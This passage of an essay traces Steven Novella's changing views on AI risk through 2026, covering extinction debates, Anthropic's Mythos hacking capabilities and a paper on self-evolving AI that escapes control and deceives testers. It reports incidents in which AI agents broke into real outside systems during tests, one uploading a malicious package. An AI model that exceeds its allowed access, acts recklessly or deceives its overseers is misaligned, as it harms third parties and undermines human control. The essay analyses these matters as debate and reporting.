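Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that warnings about extinction make other harms harder to fix. They point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that money and researchers' time are limited too, so making extinction risk a global priority would take resources away from work on surveillance, biased systems and the effects of AI on workers. Novella ranked marketing above AI run amok, but he didn't make this argument in these posts.

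They add that the remedies can conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also undermine efforts to make AI more transparent and to prevent monopolies. They don't think the extreme risk needs priority yet, partly because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials. An AI system could do without people only if the economy were fully automated, and they expect that automating it would take long enough to give plenty of warning.

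Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had already argued the opposite, that society can deal with both sets of problems at once. His center also backed several policy proposals from researchers who work on present harms. Total attention isn't fixed, and Richards and colleagues themselves accept that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers and the public to AI safety. They also accept that some measures help with both, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

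Their least convincing claim is that attention to extinction hurts work on present harms but not the reverse. If time and money are limited, each side takes them from the other. The claim makes sense only if extinction is as unlikely as they believe, or if work on present harms also prevents it. They compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable. The comparison is a fair reply to somebody who thinks the chance of extinction is tiny, but it doesn't answer people like Yudkowsky, who think it is large.

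How much addressing these harms competes with addressing loss of control depends on the remedy. The stress tests, transparency and manual override that Novella wanted for commercial AI would also help against loss of control. Retraining programs and image rights would not, and a legislature that spends its session on them has less time to write rules for AI labs.

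## How he responded to the AI of 2026

By the spring of 2026 Novella was writing about AI as something that could damage civilization, as well as a source of bad products and fake videos. In *AI May Disrupt The Internet*, published on NeuroLogica Blog on 16 April 2026, he wrote that AI was changing so quickly that governments would struggle to regulate it well. Strict rules might make a country lose its lead in an important technology, while weak ones might allow dangers that nobody had noticed. He thought the United States was leaning toward weak rules, which left everyone "at the tender mercies of tech bros".

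### The Pentagon dispute and Mythos

Both of his examples involved Anthropic. The first was its dispute with the Department of Defense over the military's use of Claude. Anthropic didn't let anyone use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, or for final targeting decisions without a human involved. By Novella's account, Dario Amodei defended the surveillance limit on ethical grounds and the targeting limit mainly as quality control, because Claude still makes things up. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "woke" and argued that a supplier shouldn't restrict lawful uses of its software.

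The targeting limit is close to the quality assurance that Novella had proposed in 2023. He mostly didn't discuss who was right in the dispute. He was interested in how a commercial product had forced people to ask whether a chief executive or the federal government should control so much power.

His second example was Mythos, a new Anthropic model. He described it as a coding app, although it is a general model in the Claude family, and saw two dangers in it. One was "vibe coding", in which people who can't program describe what they want in ordinary language and the AI writes the code. This could fill the world with software that nobody has tested for security. The more urgent danger was that Mythos had found, and could reliably exploit, software flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Much of the internet runs on open-source programs that volunteers maintain with very little money, and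 Mythos had already found ways into some of them.

Novella reported Anthropic's estimate that it was 12 to 18 months ahead of its competitors, after which equally powerful tools would spread. In the meantime, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 40 software companies early access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. He hoped that people would one day remember this as they remember the Y2K bug, "the disaster that never happened because we prevented it". The comparison is useful because a successful repair can look like a false alarm afterwards. But the programmers who prepared for the year 2000 knew the deadline and what kind of error to look for, and the companies in Project Glasswing knew neither.

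Two months later the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in the ability to find them. Novella had put more weight on the ability to find flaws. The difference matters because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, whereas attackers can often exploit flaws that others found long ago and nobody has patched. The jump suggests that defenders may have had less time than he thought, although being seven months ahead of the trend doesn't necessarily mean being seven months ahead of competitors.

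Anthropic then released a model of the same class to the general public on 9 June, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). It added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. From then on, protecting the public from misuse depended partly on how well one company's safeguards worked.

Novella had already objected to this kind of dependence. He thought Anthropic was trying to behave responsibly, but asked readers to imagine the same technology at a less scrupulous company. He wrote that people "should not rely on the noblesse oblige of tech CEOs", and he wanted security and ethical limits built into every new application. He supposed that wrecking the internet would be bad for business. That may restrain a large company with a reputation to protect, but would do less to restrain a small one desperate to catch up.

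He also criticized the federal government, saying it had no apparent interest in regulating AI and was trying to stop the states from doing it. The first accusation is slightly too strong. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump still wanted to override state rules in March 2026, but he had begun to embrace some regulation, including nods to child safety and electricity prices. Those two issues have little to do with hacking tools.

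Novella trusted neither the executives nor the government that would have to restrain them, which left him without an obvious regulator. He suggested that the companies in Project Glasswing might grow into an organization for developing AI safely. But that organization would still depend on the executives' goodwill, so safety would depend mostly on his other proposal, international standards that China would also accept.

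### The nuclear comparison

In this post, Novella wrote that he thinks of AI "like nuclear weapons". He added that AI is a very different kind of threat, so the comparison is mostly about the remedy. He thought both technologies were powerful enough to need international agreements "so that we don't accidentally destroy our civilization". The word "accidentally" fits his examples, which were badly tested code and hacking tools that spread before anyone has repaired the software they attack, rather than machines rebelling against their makers.

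The comparison still brings him closer to the extinction statement, which also mentioned nuclear war, and to Sam Altman's idea of an international regulator. Novella didn't work out what an agreement on AI should limit, which is the hard part. Inspectors can count missiles and look for enrichment plants, but an AI model is a file that people can copy, and checking the safety of every application in a foreign country would be very difficult. The data centers that train the largest models are much easier to find. An agreement that borrowed from nuclear arms control would therefore probably limit training, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted, but Novella didn't ask for that.

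### AI that evolves by itself

Two weeks later, in NeuroLogica Blog's *Evolving AI* (2026), he discussed *Evolvable AI*, a new paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the journal PNAS. They warned of AI systems that can "undergo Darwinian evolution" and argued that debates on AI safety and existential risk had underrated the possibility.

Evolution can start with very little. In programs such as Avida and Tierra, pieces of code copy themselves, mutate at random and compete for computing resources. Novella would love to see these simulations become more sophisticated, but he worried about AI systems that could develop themselves in the same way. Müller and colleagues distinguished two ways this could happen. In a "breeder" scenario, people choose which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody chooses, and the systems that are best at getting copied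 spread.

Novella thought that breeding AI wisely could keep it under control and even make it more predictable. He still saw some risk, because breeders could produce an AI more intelligent than people, which has never happened in animal breeding, and lose control of its unplanned behavior. He considered the ecosystem far more dangerous, because evolution would favor cheating, parasitism and deception whenever they helped a system spread.

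He accepted the bleakest part of the argument, writing that evolving AI would "essentially be impossible to control". Any control would work like an antibiotic, killing the susceptible bacteria and leaving the resistant ones to multiply. AI could also adapt much faster than bacteria, because it could test billions of possibilities in moments, design its own changes instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and pass on what it had learned. He thought that with enough power and resources, such systems would probably become more intelligent than humans in at least some ways, "even short of true sentience".

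In 2023 he had called the fear of losing control vague, and this is a detailed account of how it could happen. It also avoids one weakness of the usual argument, because nobody has to give the system a badly chosen goal. Natural selection would favor any behavior that got the system copied.

The account depends on AI systems escaping human selection, and people still mostly decide which ones to train, copy and run. The philosopher Maarten Boudry made this kind of objection in *Domesticated, not feral*, published in PNAS in July, and his subtitle describes evolvable AI as "not yet a Darwinian threat". *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, a post on the blog prior probability, contrasts the two papers and leaves open which is right. Novella pointed out that current systems already lie and cheat, but this is weak evidence for the evolutionary argument because ordinary training can also produce cheating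 if it rewards results that merely look right.

The recommended precaution was to run evolving AI only in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the outside world, until people had tested and understood it. Novella wondered whether that was enough, since a deceptive system might trick its users into thinking it was safe and then change its behavior after they released it. He said this sounded like a science-fiction horror story, and that people might already be in the first act.

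### The break-ins

Isolation did fail a few months later, through human error rather than deception by the models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

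Meta confirmed a break-in similar to Anthropic's, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered real companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor.

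These incidents are much better evidence for Novella's fear of accidents than for the risk of extinction. But they pose a problem for his 2023 preference for testing systems after training, because Anthropic's four incidents happened during such testing.

### The extinction debate

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a viral post warning that humanity was on a collision course with extinction. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. He told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years.

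Some people who stayed in the field were almost as alarmed. Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as writing that "AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Hubinger considered current models low-risk. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris went further, giving perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally. Wennerberg thought both men communicated badly, Hubinger because he sounded as if he were sharing a fun fact and Shlegeris because he buried his warning in dry qualifications.

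The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that AI was already causing harm and posed many real risks, but that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. He also defended the whistleblower Coxon against false stories about his career. He thought Coxon was in a good position to report what people at the two companies believed, but considered some of Coxon's other claims speculative or outside his expertise. Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the prediction "absolutely preposterous".

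Novella expressed skepticism about AI doom on 19 October in *Not Buying the AI Doomism*, a post listed in RSS Parrot's *NeuroLogica Blog* feed. He began by saying that the hottest topic of 2026 seemed to be whether AI would cause a cataclysm, "even including mass human death or extinction". He described the topic as "like catnip to journalists and social media" because it is so easy to sensationalize. Two weeks later he made a similar complaint about the question of AI consciousness, which he thought the media found compelling partly because the technology industry encouraged it.

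The title shows that he rejected doomism, which could mean rejecting the claim that AI will soon kill everyone, that it probably will, or that it ever could. His April posts fit the first two readings better than the third, because he had just described AI systems that nobody could control. This is an inference, and the opening of the October post doesn't settle it.

Novella's complaint about the coverage was reasonable, and others shared it. Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. But a story's appeal to journalists is no evidence that it is false, since a true one would interest them just as much. Novella had made much the same point in April, when he wrote that a technology can be hyped and still be disruptive.

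### Replies to the skeptics

The angriest reply to a skeptic that autumn was aimed at the psychologist Steven Pinker, not Novella. The blogger Scott Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined because he considered such debates confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and he published his reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that he had proposed the debate because he thought Pinker's public writing on the subject was "dishonorable", not to seek truth. He had accused Pinker of personal attacks, which Pinker denied. In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* and wrote about the difference between "AI safety and AI doom".

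The charge of personal attacks matters beyond that quarrel, because explaining why people believe a warning doesn't show that the warning is wrong. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) gave skeptics something more definite to answer by dividing the view that superintelligence is coming soon into three claims. The first is that AI will take over most of the work of building better AI within a few years, which will speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

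Williams thought it would be wrong to dismiss people who believe these claims as charlatans, because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. He also noted that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. A skeptic who is right about the timetable can therefore still be wrong about the danger. This matters for Novella, who had mostly doubted the speed. In April he wrote that a disruptive technology often takes longer than the hype suggests but that in the long run "the hype will not only be realized but exceeded". If that is true of AI, slower progress gives people more time to prepare but doesn't remove the danger.

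### What changed after 2023

Novella's views changed most clearly on regulation. He was wary of it in 2023, but by April 2026 he wanted governments to regulate AI properly and blamed Washington for doing too little. The change was gradual, as he already supported rules on deepfakes by 2025. Those rules were about what people made with AI, but in 2026 he was also concerned with what the systems themselves could do. He did not ask laboratories to stop training stronger models in either of his April posts.

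His view of catastrophe through misuse or accident changed less than it might seem. In March 2023 he had called the collapse of civilization from narrow AI unlikely but "not impossible". In April 2026 he wrote about accidentally destroying civilization without adding that it was unlikely, and his example was Mythos instead of social media algorithms. He gave no probability either time, so it's unclear how much more likely he thought a catastrophe had become.

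It is harder to show that he changed his mind about extinction. He didn't use the word in April 2023, and in October 2026 he used it while rejecting doomism. Between those dates he accepted that self-evolving AI would be impossible to control. That is an important step in the argument for extinction, but the argument also needs a last step, in which such systems gain the power to kill nearly everyone and then do it. He may also be closer to some of the people giving warnings than his title suggests. If Hubinger's estimate is only a little above 10%, Hubinger also expects humanity to survive the decade, and the two men could disagree mainly about how much effort a risk of that size deserves.
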